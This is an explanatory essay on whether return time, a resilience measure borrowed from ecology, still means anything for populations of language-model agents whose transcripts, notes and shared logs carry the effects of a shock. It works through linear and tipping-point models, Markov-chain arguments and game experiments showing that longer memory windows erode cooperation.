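# Agent memory and in-context learning as obstacles to measuring return to equilibrium

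## What return time measures and what language-model agents remember

Return time is a measure of resilience, or how quickly a system recovers from a disturbance. An investigator disturbs the system, removes the disturbance, and times how long the system takes to come back within a stated distance of its earlier condition. Ecologists apply the measure to animal populations, but it also works for share prices or anything else that can be recorded at intervals. Populations of language-model agents are another natural place to try it. An agent here is a program in which a large language model, a neural network that continues text, repeatedly reads a description of its situation and picks an action. A population is a group of such programs that interact. Agents often keep written records of what has happened to them, which makes the meaning of a return time uncertain.

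Suppose twenty agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The experimenter pairs them at random in every round, and after a while about 80% of them cooperate. Then the experimenter forces ten of the agents to defect for five rounds. If the other ten carry on as before, cooperation falls to 40%. Resilience studies call the forced defection a shock, a disturbance that the experimenter deliberately applies and then removes. They call the share of cooperating agents the observable, the quantity that the experimenter tracks. When the shock ends, the payoffs, model and instructions are the same as before, but the transcripts have changed. Each agent's prompt now includes rounds in which its partners defected. An agent that reads about those rounds may well defect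 too, which adds another defection to its next partner's transcript.

The case is hypothetical. No known study compares how long one agent population takes, under different memory settings, to return to equilibrium after a shock. The relevant evidence is indirect and comes from ecology, mathematical models, experiments on one or two language models at a time, and unshocked agent populations.

### The linear model

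Let x stand for the displacement, the gap between the observable and its earlier value: 40 percentage points at the moment the override ends. In the simplest account of recovery the gap closes at a speed proportional to its own size,

dx/dt = −kx,

where k is the recovery rate. The solution is x(t) = x₀e^(−kt), with x₀ the displacement at the start, and the time that x takes to shrink to a fraction f of x₀ is

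T = ln(1/f) / k.

When f is a tenth, ln(1/f) is about 2.3. At k = 0.2 per round, the displacement shrinks to a tenth of its initial size in 11.5 rounds, as cooperation climbs from 40% to 76%. At k = 0.02, the same climb takes 115 rounds. In this model, return time is inversely proportional to recovery rate, so either can be calculated from the other.

The formula no longer contains the starting displacement x₀. The ecologist Stuart Pimm relied on this in 1991 when he defined resilience by the time a displacement takes to decay to a specified fraction of its initial value. *Return times and resilience*, which quotes his definition, points out that outside the linear model, return time is independent of x₀ only for very small displacements. Even in the linear model, it is independent of x₀ only if the target is a fixed fraction of x₀. If "recovered" instead means within 4 points of the old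 value, the return time is ln(x₀/4)/k, and at k = 0.2 a 20-point shock takes 8 rounds and a 40-point shock takes 11.5.

Pimm tried in 1984 to bring order to ecology's many words for stability, and Pimm, Donohue and colleagues (2019) concede in *Measuring resilience is essential to understand it* that he did not completely succeed. They want to keep recovery separate from resistance, which is how little a shock moves the system. A system that falls further has more to recover, so the time to full recovery mixes the two properties. They propose timing the recovery of a fixed fraction of the loss instead, like the half-life of a radioactive substance. After the attacks of September 2001, the US stock market fell 14% and took seven trading days to recover half of the loss. In the crash of 1987, it fell 23% and took 85 trading days to recover half.

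C. S. Holling, another ecologist, had used "resilience" differently. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) defined stability as the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and resilience as the ability to absorb disturbance and persist with the same internal relationships. A system can be resilient without being stable. His example was the spruce budworm, an insect of Canadian forests that is rare for decades and then breaks out and kills most of the mature fir. The forest is very unstable, since its populations do not return to constant numbers, but it persists because the outbreaks renew the mix of trees on which the insect and its enemies depend. Holling's measure of resilience is the size of the domain of attraction, the region from which a system can still return. Return time measures how quickly a system recovers, but gives little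 information about how far it could have been pushed and still recovered.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

The two ideas meet near a tipping point, a threshold at which a small change in conditions produces a large shift in the state of a system. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, illustrate the connection with a short model. Write s for the share of agents that defect, and let

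ds/dt = c(s − a)(s − b),

with c positive and a smaller than b. The share stays put at a and at b. Just above or below a it moves back towards a, which is therefore a stable equilibrium; at b the slightest push sends it away, so b marks the edge of the region from which the population returns to a. Close to a, a small displacement shrinks at the rate c(b − a). The recovery rate is thus proportional to the distance between the equilibrium and the edge.

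If c = 1, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the recovery rate is 0.2. Suppose a change such as a larger reward for defecting lowers b to 0.12. Defection still rests at 10%, so the population looks the same, but its recovery rate has fallen to 0.02, and a small displacement now takes 115 rounds to shrink by 90%, up from 11.5. If b falls all the way to a, the rate reaches zero and small displacements no longer shrink exponentially. This fall in recovery rate as a system nears a tipping point is called critical slowing down. Scheffer and colleagues report that in models it usually begins far from the threshold. Egbert van Nes and Marten Scheffer had pointed out in 2007 that timing the return from a small disturbance therefore gives some indication of how near a large shift is. The disturbance can be tiny, so the test need not tip the system.

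Experiments in simple systems support the basic prediction that recovery slows near a tipping point. Scheffer and colleagues cite controlled work on lasers and neurons. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) found the slowing in a living system, as described in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, and *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse* reports direct observation of it in laboratory yeast. However, Pimm and colleagues consider the evidence for tipping points in nature at large limited, and they add that nobody can locate a threshold in a complex system beforehand without models and experiments.

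A long return time may mean a low recovery rate, which is a weak pull near the old equilibrium, or it may mean that the shock was large enough to carry the system close to the boundary past which it does not return. *Return times and resilience* makes this ambiguity its main point. In the model with b = 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.2, a shock that lifts defection from 10% to 20% takes 14.7 rounds to shrink to a tenth. A shock that lifts it to 29% takes 26 rounds, because the pull in either direction is weak near the boundary at 30%. A shock that lifts it past 30% has no return time. An experimenter who uses one big burst of defection cannot tell which of the two caused a slow return, and would do better to try bursts of several sizes.

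Chance fluctuations can be used to estimate the recovery rate, k, without a shock. If random disturbances of constant size hit the population every round, the correlation between successive displacements is e^(−k). As k falls from 0.2 to 0.02, this correlation rises from 0.82 to 0.98 and the variance grows about eightfold. Scheffer and colleagues describe a slowed system as having a longer "memory" for perturbations, meaning only that its present state resembles its recent past. Agents also have literal memory, and a transcript can make successive rounds alike even when no threshold is near.

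### What the measure takes for granted

Reading a return time as a property of the population requires four assumptions.

1. The shock is over.
2. The settings (payoffs, model, instructions, the way the experimenter forms pairs) are the same as before it.
3. The next step depends only on the present value of the observable.
4. The old equilibrium still exists, and it draws the population back from wherever the shock left it.

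It can be hard to tell whether a shock has ended, even with fish. Holling describes how intensive fishing drove down lake sturgeon, lake herring and whitefish in the Great Lakes, and none of these stocks showed any sign of returning once the pressure relaxed. He took this as evidence that fishing had moved them from one domain of attraction to another. Writing about collapsed fish stocks in general, Pimm and colleagues object that fishing may have continued, directly or as bycatch, or that the fish may have evolved. If fishing continued, the shock had not ended and the return time had not begun. In the agent population, the override certainly ends because the experimenter controls it, but it is less clear whether the record it leaves counts as a continuation of the shock.

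Khalighi, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Memory reshapes stability landscapes*, distinguish disturbances that change a system's parameters from disturbances that change only its state. A burst of defection looks like a change in state. But a language model learns its circumstances only from its prompt, which contains both the instructions and the transcript. If the experimenter treats the transcript as a parameter, the burst has changed the parameters, and the comparison with the earlier condition is invalid. If the experimenter treats it as part of the state, the state has many more components than the share of cooperators, and measuring them all may keep return time valid.

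The equation dx/dt = −kx also assumes, without stating it, that the present value of the observable determines its future. Only the current x appears on the right-hand side, so two populations at 60% cooperation must have the same future, even if one is recovering from a burst of defection and the other has been at 60% since the start. There is no reason to expect this of agents with transcripts, because their next round depends on the full state, including every context, stored note and shared log. Khalighi and colleagues argue that much work on sudden shifts in ecosystems makes the same unstated assumption. In 1,000 randomly parameterised models with two stable conditions, they added a term that makes the present rate of change depend on the past. Memory slowed recovery and raised the size of disturbance needed to tip a system into its other condition. The models are equations in one variable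 and contain no agents, so they show that memory can lengthen a return time, but not how large the effect would be in a population that reads its own history.

The Center for Resilience's *Resilience Definitions* notes that the return-time notion of resilience assumes a system with a single equilibrium. The population in such a system always returns to that equilibrium eventually, but if there were a second one, it could settle there instead.

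### Where agents keep the past

Agent memory is most commonly stored in the prompt. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the program around it writes earlier events into the text that the model reads before it acts. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. Its agents meet in random pairs and try to choose the same word from a list of two. Each agent's prompt contains a record of its last H interactions, where H is the memory window. The record lists the agent's own choice, its partner's choice, whether they matched and the accumulated score. To simulate large populations, the researchers obtained the model's probability of producing each word for every possible record, stored these probabilities in a table, and had the simulated agents draw their words from it. The results were close to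 those of direct runs. An agent's record therefore determines its probability of choosing each word. With two words and a window of five interactions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of choices, and which one an agent holds cannot be determined from the current popularity of a word.

The effects of a shock can outlast the agents' memory window. In a game where every agent plays once a round and sees the last ten rounds, the last forced defection disappears from every prompt ten rounds after the burst ends. By then, some agents have defected in response, and other agents see those defections and may defect in turn. Whether the effects fade or persist depends on how strongly agents react to what they read.

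That reaction is in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by the text in its prompt. A model given the lines "3 → 6, 7 → 14, 10 → 20, 8 →" will probably continue with 16, while the same model given "3 → 4, 7 → 8, 10 → 11, 8 →" will probably write 9. Its weights, the numbers that training fixed, are identical in both cases. Without the examples, nothing in the prompt would favour either answer. A transcript full of defections may affect an agent in the same way, by serving as examples of how the game goes.

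Accumulated text influences more than number patterns. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models with an empty context, let them debate or read, and then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate over moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% and its choices of action, measured through the tools it picked, by 40.6%. Material not meant to persuade had weaker but not negligible effects. Grok 4 shifted by 27.2% on political questions after reading texts from the opposing side, while GPT-5 shifted by only 1.7% after doing its own research. In one-sided persuasion, stated beliefs changed early, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. This matters for a burst of defection because a longer burst leaves more text, and an experimenter who only asked the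 agents for their opinions could miss part of its effect. The study tested 2025 models alone or in pairs, with the context still in place at the final measurement, so it shows that accumulated text changes behaviour but not how long a group takes to recover.

Persistent memory consists of notes or records that an agent keeps outside the prompt and retrieves later. Geng and colleagues mention that commercial assistants have recently begun to use it. It could make recovery irregular. A note that a certain partner defected may go unread for a hundred rounds and then enter the prompt when the two agents meet again. A population that appeared to have recovered could then relapse without a new shock, even if the transcripts had been cleared.

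A shared log is a record that many agents read and write, such as a common message board or a table of each player's past conduct. An agent that joined after the burst can read about it in the log, and an agent that never met a defector can begin to distrust its partners because of what it reads there. The log would remain even if every agent in the population were replaced.

### Hysteresis and slow recovery

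Cooperation may still be below 80% some time after the burst because of either hysteresis or slow recovery. In hysteresis, the system's state depends on the path it took, so it stays in a different state even after the experimenter restores the same settings. In slow recovery, the system is still returning when observation stops.

Holling's lakes provide an example of each. Herring numbers in Lake Erie collapsed in the early 1920s, before the water was at its worst, and did not recover when fishing eased. He interprets this as hysteresis. Lakes that had received sewage for years did return towards their former condition after engineers diverted it, but gradually, at a pace that depended on the nutrients still being released from the sediment. A shared log that agents keep consulting could slow recovery in much the same way, for as long as they can still see the old entries.

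Hysteresis breaks the assumption that the old equilibrium exists and draws the population back. In a bistable population, which has two stable conditions under the same settings, a shock can leave the population on the wrong side of the boundary between them even though the old equilibrium still exists. The return time is then undefined, however long the experiment runs. Memory is one possible cause, but groups without memory can also fail to return.

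Recovery can be slow without violating any of the four assumptions. The linear model with k = 0.02 satisfies all of them, yet fifty rounds after a 40-point shock it still has 14.7 points to recover. This is its residual displacement, the gap between shocked and reference behaviour at the end of observation. With k = 0.2, the gap after fifty rounds would be far too small to detect. When stored records cause the delay, however, slow recovery does violate the assumption that the next step depends only on the present observable. The pace may then change as entries drop out of the window or are retrieved from storage, so a single k fitted to the early rounds may predict the later ones poorly. If an observer stops at round fifty and finds cooperation at 65%, the result fits slow recovery at k = 0.02 and a population that has settled permanently at 65% equally well.

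## First view: return time still applies if memory counts as part of the state

Once agents keep transcripts, the share of cooperators no longer determines the next step. On the first view, this is only because the experimenter left memory out of the state. A pendulum's position alone does not determine where it will be a moment later, because it may be moving left or right, but its position and velocity together do. Similarly, the share of cooperators together with every transcript, note and log determines how likely each next step is. A return time for this full state would be as meaningful as one for a fish stock.

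This view is a reconstruction from work on language models, control theory and random processes, as no known author argues it for shocked agent populations. Its starting point does appear in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025), which defines an agent's state as all the information the agent retains at each step. The paper treats the agent's behaviour as a Markov process, a random process whose next step depends only on the present state. The justification is that agents often run for much longer than their context can hold, so they have to condense their past into a form they can carry forward.

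*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, distinguishes the whole memory store from the part that an agent retrieves at a given step. Only the retrieved part affects the next action, but the rest may affect a later one, so the state has to include the whole store, not just the prompt.

### An agent's memory written as a state

Flint and colleagues work this out exactly for their two-word coordination game, called a naming game. An agent that remembers h interactions is in the state

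M = {a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …, a_h, b_h},

where aᵢ is the word it proposed in a remembered interaction and bᵢ is its partner's word. In this state it proposes the first of the two words with probability q(M). Each new interaction adds a pair to the end of the list, and once the list holds H pairs, the oldest pair drops out. For H = 5, the window in their prompts, there are (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 possible states, including the short lists of agents that have only just started.

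The state of a very large population is then the set of fractions x_k, the share of agents in each memory state k. These change according to

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term takes every agent that interacts out of its old state, and the double sum puts it into its new one. Only present fractions appear on the right-hand side, although every agent acts on its history.

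This equation has recovery rates near a consensus, where every remembered word is the same. Flint and colleagues linearize it there and compute the eigenvalues, the rates at which small displacements in different directions grow or shrink. If the largest eigenvalue is negative, the consensus is stable, and the size of that eigenvalue determines the speed of the last part of the return. For Qwen QwQ-32B choosing between "man" and "woman", it is −0.447 at consensus on "woman" and −0.028 at consensus on "man", where the unit of time is one interaction per agent on average. Late in the return, a small displacement therefore takes about 5 interactions per agent to shrink tenfold around "woman" and about 82 around "man", with the same model and memory window.

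The difference comes from how strongly agents react to wrong words. When an experimenter forces a wrong word on one agent, it stays in that agent's list and its partner's for five more interactions. Each further wrong choice it prompts also enters two lists for five interactions. If agents did not react to wrong words at all, the eigenvalue would be −1, the rate at which lists turn over. If the eigenvalue were zero, wrong words would prompt new ones exactly as fast as old ones dropped out of the lists.

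Flint and colleagues calculated these rates but did not test them by shocking a population. The calculation applies to small displacements in very large groups. When both consensuses are stable, a large burst could switch the group to the other word.

### What a finite window guarantees

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general argument that does not depend on the game. It considers a single model that keeps generating text, and treats the text in the context window as the model's state. At each step the model adds a token, which is a word or part of one, and once the window is full it deletes the oldest token. The vocabulary and window are both finite, so the number of possible texts is finite, though enormous. The paper proves that such a model has exactly one long-run distribution, which gives every possible text a fixed probability,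 and that the model approaches this distribution from any prompt.

The proof requires every token to have nonzero probability, so that the process can't get stuck in any text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the conditions for simpler models that predict the next token from a fixed number of preceding ones. Every context must eventually be reachable from every other, and the process must not cycle with a fixed period.

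The argument extends to a population whose context windows, notes and logs are all of limited size, because their combined text is also one of a finite number of possible texts. A shock only changes the population's starting point, and the long-run distribution does not depend on the starting point, so a shocked population must approach the same distribution as an unshocked one. The mixing time is this theory's close counterpart to return time. It is the number of steps until the probabilities of the states are within a stated distance of their long-run values.

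The guarantee is much weaker in practice than it sounds. Zekri and colleagues show that after n steps the remaining gap is at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where K is the length of the window in tokens, ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of whole windows generated so far, and ε is the smallest probability of going from one full context to another in K steps. If ε is one in a million, the bound falls to 10% only after the model has generated more than a million windows of text. For real contexts ε can be far smaller. Even if every token always had a probability of at least one in a hundred, ε for a window of 1,000 tokens could be as low as 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Convergence may be much faster than the bound, but the bound gives no usable return time.

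They also trained a tiny model on a string of zeros and ones, with a window of three tokens. At temperature 1 (temperature controls how random the choices are), it reached its long-run distribution in about 300 steps, and at temperature 2 in about 30. At 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps. The window length was the same each time, so the length of an agent's memory does not by itself determine how long a shock lasts. The agents in the naming game ran at temperature 0.5.

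If some outputs have zero probability, the guarantee no longer holds. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) makes this distinction for two players who each remember only the previous round. If they sometimes make mistakes, the game has one long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. If they never make mistakes, the game may have several long-run distributions, and the players end up in a fixed cycle.

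Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move will keep cooperating until an experimenter forces one of them to defect once. From then on they alternate, one defecting while the other cooperates, and cooperation stays at 50%. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, the effect of the forced defection shrinks by 2% a round and falls to a tenth of its original size after 114 rounds, although each player remembers only one round. It shrinks because mistakes also lower cooperation in an undisturbed pair to 50%. The two pairs converge, but neither returns to full cooperation. A unique long-run distribution guarantees a return to the earlier condition only if the population had already settled into that distribution before the shock.

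The argument also requires a limit on how large the records can grow. *Chains with complete connections*, which covers processes that depend on their entire past, notes that several different processes can fit the same transition probabilities. Agents whose records grow without limit therefore need separate treatment.

### Fading memory

Control engineers ask a similar question about circuits and machines, where the influence of an input should ideally fade over time. The mathematician Vito Volterra called this fading an "extremely natural postulate". *Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) compares several precise versions of the idea for recurrent neural networks, in which each state depends on the previous state and the current input. A network is state forgetting if two copies that start in different states and then receive the same inputs become ever more alike. It is input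 forgetting if two copies that received different inputs in the past become ever more alike once their inputs are identical.

After a shock, an experimenter hopes for something close to input forgetting. One population received the forced defections as inputs and another did not, but both have received the same inputs since. The definitions don't account for chance, so for agents that choose their words with some randomness, the experimenter would have to compare probabilities.

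Forgetting in this sense can be arbitrarily slow. *Echo state networks are universal* (2018) points out that the fading memory property, a relative of input forgetting, does not specify how fast a system forgets. A population could have this property and still need ten thousand rounds to recover. The experimenter has to measure the rate, and the design of the memory can help predict it. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, find that a store too small to hold everything it should track forgets on a time scale set by its capacity. Their theory predicted the accuracy of such stores to within 0.02 on average.

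### A worked example

The equations below are an illustration with invented numbers. Let x be the displacement of behaviour, such as the shortfall in cooperation, and let m be the displacement of memory, such as the excess of defections in what agents can read. Suppose that

dx/dt = −0.5x + 0.2m

dm/dt = 0.2x − d·m.

Left alone, behaviour returns at a rate of 0.5 per round. Bad records hold it back, and bad behaviour creates more bad records. The number d is the rate at which old records disappear. A shock sets x to 1 and leaves m at 0, and without memory x would simply decay as e^(−0.5t). With d = 0.1, the solution is

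x(t) = 0.854e^(−0.583t) + 0.146e^(−0.017t).

Most of the shock disappears within a few rounds, but about 15% of it decays at a rate of 0.017 per round, with a time constant (the time it takes to shrink to 37%) of 58 rounds. If behaviour and memory did not affect each other, their time constants would be only 2 rounds and 10 rounds.

| Memory | Slow rate per round | Time constant (rounds) | x falls below 10% | x falls below 5% |
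|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 | 4.6 rounds | 6 rounds |
| d = 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 7.7 rounds | 13.9 rounds |
| d = 0.1 | 0.017 | 58 | 22 rounds | 63 rounds |
| d = 0.08 | 0 | none | never; x settles at 13.8% | never |
| d = 0.06 | grows by 0.017 | none | never; x falls to about 16%, then rises | never |

At d = 0.08, part of the shock remains permanently, and at lower values of d the shock grows. This growth must eventually stop because a share cannot exceed 100%, but the linear equations don't include that limit because they describe only small displacements. As d falls towards 0.08, the population shows critical slowing down, even though its payoffs, its model and the way its agents respond to what they read do not change. On the first view, this is a real loss of resilience, and return time measures it correctly.

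The example also shows that the observable x alone is not enough to predict how long the rest of the recovery will take. With d = 0.1, x is at 10% of the original shock after 22 rounds and takes another 40 rounds to halve. In a population that starts at the same x with clean records, x halves in 1.5 rounds. An experimenter who fitted a single recovery rate to the first two rounds after the shock would get 0.45 per round and expect x to reach 10% in about 5 rounds.

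It is possible to remove m from the equations altogether. If the records start clean, then

dx/dt = −0.5x(t) + 0.04 ∫₀ᵗ e^(−0.1(t−s)) x(s) ds.

The present rate of change now depends on the whole past of x, but the solution is the same as before. In *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals*, Herrera-Marín (2026) proves that, for linear systems in general, eliminating hidden variables turns a system without memory into one with memory, and adding variables turns it back. A few extra variables are enough if the influence of the past decays as a sum of exponentials, but power-law decay requires infinitely many.

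Herrera-Marín also shows that the pull on an observable must include feedback through the hidden variables. In the example, the corrected pull is 0.5 − (0.2 × 0.2)/d, which is 0.1 when d = 0.1 and zero when d = 0.08, where recovery stops. At d = 0.1 the corrected pull differs from the slow rate, but both reach zero at d = 0.08.

### The experimenter sees only part of the state

The main objection to the first view is that an experimenter usually measures only the share of cooperators, not the full state. Herrera-Marín describes any single measured quantity as a projection of a larger system. He proves that no finite record of such a quantity can identify the hidden memory without assumptions about its form. For any number H, there are two systems with stable hidden parts whose memory effects are identical up to lag H but differ at lag H + 1.

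The construction is a row of hidden cells. A displacement of the observable enters the first cell and moves one cell each round, and only the last cell feeds back into the observable. Suppose the observable keeps 80% of its displacement each round, the row has 101 cells, and a tenth of the displacement that enters the row returns to the observable. After a 40-point shock, the displacement falls below 4 points in 11 rounds and is practically zero by round 50. Until round 102, an otherwise identical system without the row would look the same. The displacement then reappears, and by round 105 it reaches 8 points. An experimenter who stopped at round 100 would have reported a return time of 11 rounds. In an agent population, a stored note that resurfaces late could have this effect.

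The problem also arises in systems not built to illustrate it. Herrera-Marín analysed a 4,400-year climate simulation in which the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, collapses as fresh water is added and recovers after the flow of fresh water is reduced. At the same rate of freshwater input, the weak circulation during the collapse differed from the weak circulation during the recovery by only 0.06 standard deviations in strength, but by about 3 in depth and 3.6 in the shape of the flow. After the strength had recovered, the circulation still responded differently to disturbances. This is a single run of a climate model, so it cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect in agents. It does suggest testing agents by shocking a recovered population again and comparing its response with that of a population that has never been shocked.

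Fluctuations are no more reliable than shocks as a source of information. Rising variance is usually read as a sign of an approaching tipping point, which assumes that each random disturbance is independent of the last. In *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations*, Kuehn, Lux and Neamţu (2022) study disturbances that are correlated over time. In one of their models, variance levels off near the tipping point instead of growing without limit. An experimenter who measures only cooperation could mistake the unseen effects of transcripts for correlated disturbances of this kind, and misjudge how close the population is to tipping.

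Sometimes a projection is still good enough. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them discuss a decision for ten rounds, with all their earlier arguments in the prompt. They pooled many conversations and recorded only whether the two copies agreed. If a is the chance that an agreeing pair disagrees on the next turn and b is the chance of the opposite change, a Markov process predicts that agreement will approach b/(a + b), with the gap multiplied by 1 − a − b each turn. Across three open-weight models and five sets of scenarios, the prediction missed the observed rate by 7.06% on average. Using the last two turns instead of one reduced the error only to 6.26%, so the rest of the transcript seems to have mattered little for the pooled rate.

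That is the simple exponential approach to equilibrium that return time assumes, and it occurred in models with long memories. But ten rounds is a short run, and the conversations began in disagreement rather than being shocked out of a settled state. Simhi and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect agreement in the models' internal activity. They found that after a change of mind, the models stated their agreement before this internal signal had fully shifted, so stated agreement can look settled too early.

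A description of the state can also omit something that affects behaviour but should not. Guo and Guo tested whether models that read an access log could tell whether a service currently had permission to act. The correct answer depends only on a short list of current permissions, but the models' answers also depended on the length of the log. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.83 after 8 events and 0.48 after 256, where 0.5 is guessing. When a service had lost its permission and later regained it, the same model wrongly refused in 11 of 19 cases at 64 events, and a 7-billion-parameter model refused in 15 of 19. The permission had returned to its earlier value, but the models still acted on the withdrawal. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.95 after 256 events and 0.87 after 1,024, so stronger models have the problem at longer log lengths. These tests used single models answering questions, but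 they show that a summary of the facts may be the wrong state for predicting what agents will do.

Still, an agent population has an advantage over an ocean, because contexts, notes and logs are files. An experimenter can save them all before a shock, compare them afterwards and restart the population from any saved point. In the naming game, the comparison involves 1,365 fractions. With a window of ten interactions it would involve about 1.4 million, and for agents that write free text the list of states is unmanageable. The experimenter must then replace the records with a few numbers, such as the proportion of remembered rounds that contain a defection. Those numbers are again a projection, but the experimenter can test it by checking whether populations with the same numbers and different histories recover at the same pace.

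## Second view: agents that keep a record have no earlier state to return to

On the second view, a population's files after a shock will always differ from those saved before it, because the agents have kept writing and part of what they wrote is about the shock. If so, the population never returns to its earlier state, and there is no return time to measure. No known author puts the argument in quite this form. It is a reconstruction from experiments that vary how much agents remember, and from the explanations given with the results.

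### Records that only grow

The argument is strongest for an append-only record, one that agents can add to but never cut or edit. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) excluded unlimited memory from their experiments partly because it "would make early interactions permanently informative".

Taken literally, the argument also applies to an undisturbed population, whose records grow every round even if it keeps cooperating at 80%. The more serious claim is that a disturbance can change the rule by which agents act. Before a burst of defection, an agent whose partner has just cooperated will cooperate. After the burst, the same agent in the same situation may defect, because it has also read about the burst. If the record counts as part of the situation, as on the first view, the rule is unchanged but the situation will never occur again. Either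 way, ending the burst does not restore the earlier condition.

How much this matters depends on how agents use the record, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the record holds n rounds, that a share s of them are defections, and that each new round adds a defection with probability g·s. The number g measures how strongly agents react to what they read. On average,

ds/dn = −(1 − g)s/n,

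so s shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1−g)). Take agents that read 20 rounds of cooperation and then five rounds of forced defection, and let g be 0.5. They defect 10% of the time when the burst ends, and need nearly 2,500 more rounds to get down to 1%. With a window of ten rounds and the same g, the defection rate would fall to a tenth of its starting value in 27 rounds.

Return time also depends on the population's age. If the agents had cooperated for 200 rounds before the burst, they would defect only 1.2% of the time when it ended, but would need more than 20,000 rounds to reduce that tenfold. The recovery rate in this model is (1 − g)/n, which falls as the record gets longer. No tipping point is nearby, although a falling recovery rate normally suggests one.

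If g is below 1, the shock fades, however slowly. At g = 1, the share of defections stays on average where the burst left it. A window of ten rounds would not help in that case, because new defections would replace the old ones. So an append-only record can make recovery extremely slow, but only a strong reaction prevents it altogether.

Agents need not react in proportion, either. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) note in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* that GPT-4 always defected after a single defection by its opponent in experiments by Akata and colleagues. Suppose two players each defect whenever they remember a defection by the other. With a memory of one round, this is the copying rule discussed earlier, and one forced defection leaves the players taking turns defecting. With a memory of two rounds, both defect from the second round after the forced defection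 and never stop, because each always remembers a recent defection by the other.

### The Memory Curse

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence for the second view. The researchers had two or three copies of the same model play a game for up to 500 rounds. Each copy could see everyone's choices in the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers told each copy that there was a 99% chance of another round with the same opponents, and asked it to maximize its long-run payoff and to reason in writing before it chose. They tested seven open-weight models on four games, and ran each of the 28 combinations three times at each of these nine memory lengths.

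In all four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, an individual gains by acting against the group. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pool, which is increased by half and shared equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who made it also takes 2 points from the other. The trust game pays each player 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 20.

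Cooperation was usually rare when agents had no memory, rose sharply when they remembered one to three rounds, and then fell in 18 of the 28 settings as the memory window grew. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in five settings.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
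| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The effect varies in size across the 18 settings. For Mistral-7B in the trust game, cooperation fell by only three points when the window grew from 2 to 80.

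Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to what follows a single defection. The models choose with some randomness, so sooner or later one defects and its partner retaliates. A two-round window soon drops both moves from the prompt, but an 80-round window keeps them while further retaliation accumulates, until defections make up most of the prompt. In-context learning eventually outweighs any inclination to cooperate, so the models keep defecting and trust doesn't recover.

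The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. With a window of two in the trust game, Gemma-3-12B answered a defection by cooperating, to break the pattern. With a window of 80, it wrote at round 256 that its opponent kept defecting and that it had no reason to change. By round 500 of the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B with the longest window had stopped reasoning and was repeating the previous round's result. These examples are selected, but word counts across the traces also suggest that the models mainly stopped considering cooperation rather than becoming more suspicious. When the window grew from 2 to 80, words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as frequent, while GPT-OSS-20B's use of words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell by 57%.

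Identical settings could also produce opposite outcomes. In the traveler's dilemma with a window of 40, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. With three runs, those figures mean that one cooperated almost throughout and the other two almost never did. The runs had the same model, prompt and payoffs, and differed only in chance events that the record then preserved. A shock could presumably have a similar effect, turning a cooperating pair into one that almost never cooperates.

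### Replacing the history

Long records also make long prompts, which models might handle badly. To separate the two explanations, Liu and colleagues kept the prompt at 80 rounds of the trust game and replaced all but the most recent rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated.

| Model | All 80 rounds real | 40 real | 10 real | 2 real | For comparison: window of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
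| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 31.6 | 65.8 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 11.6 | 70.8 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 10.6 | 46.0 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
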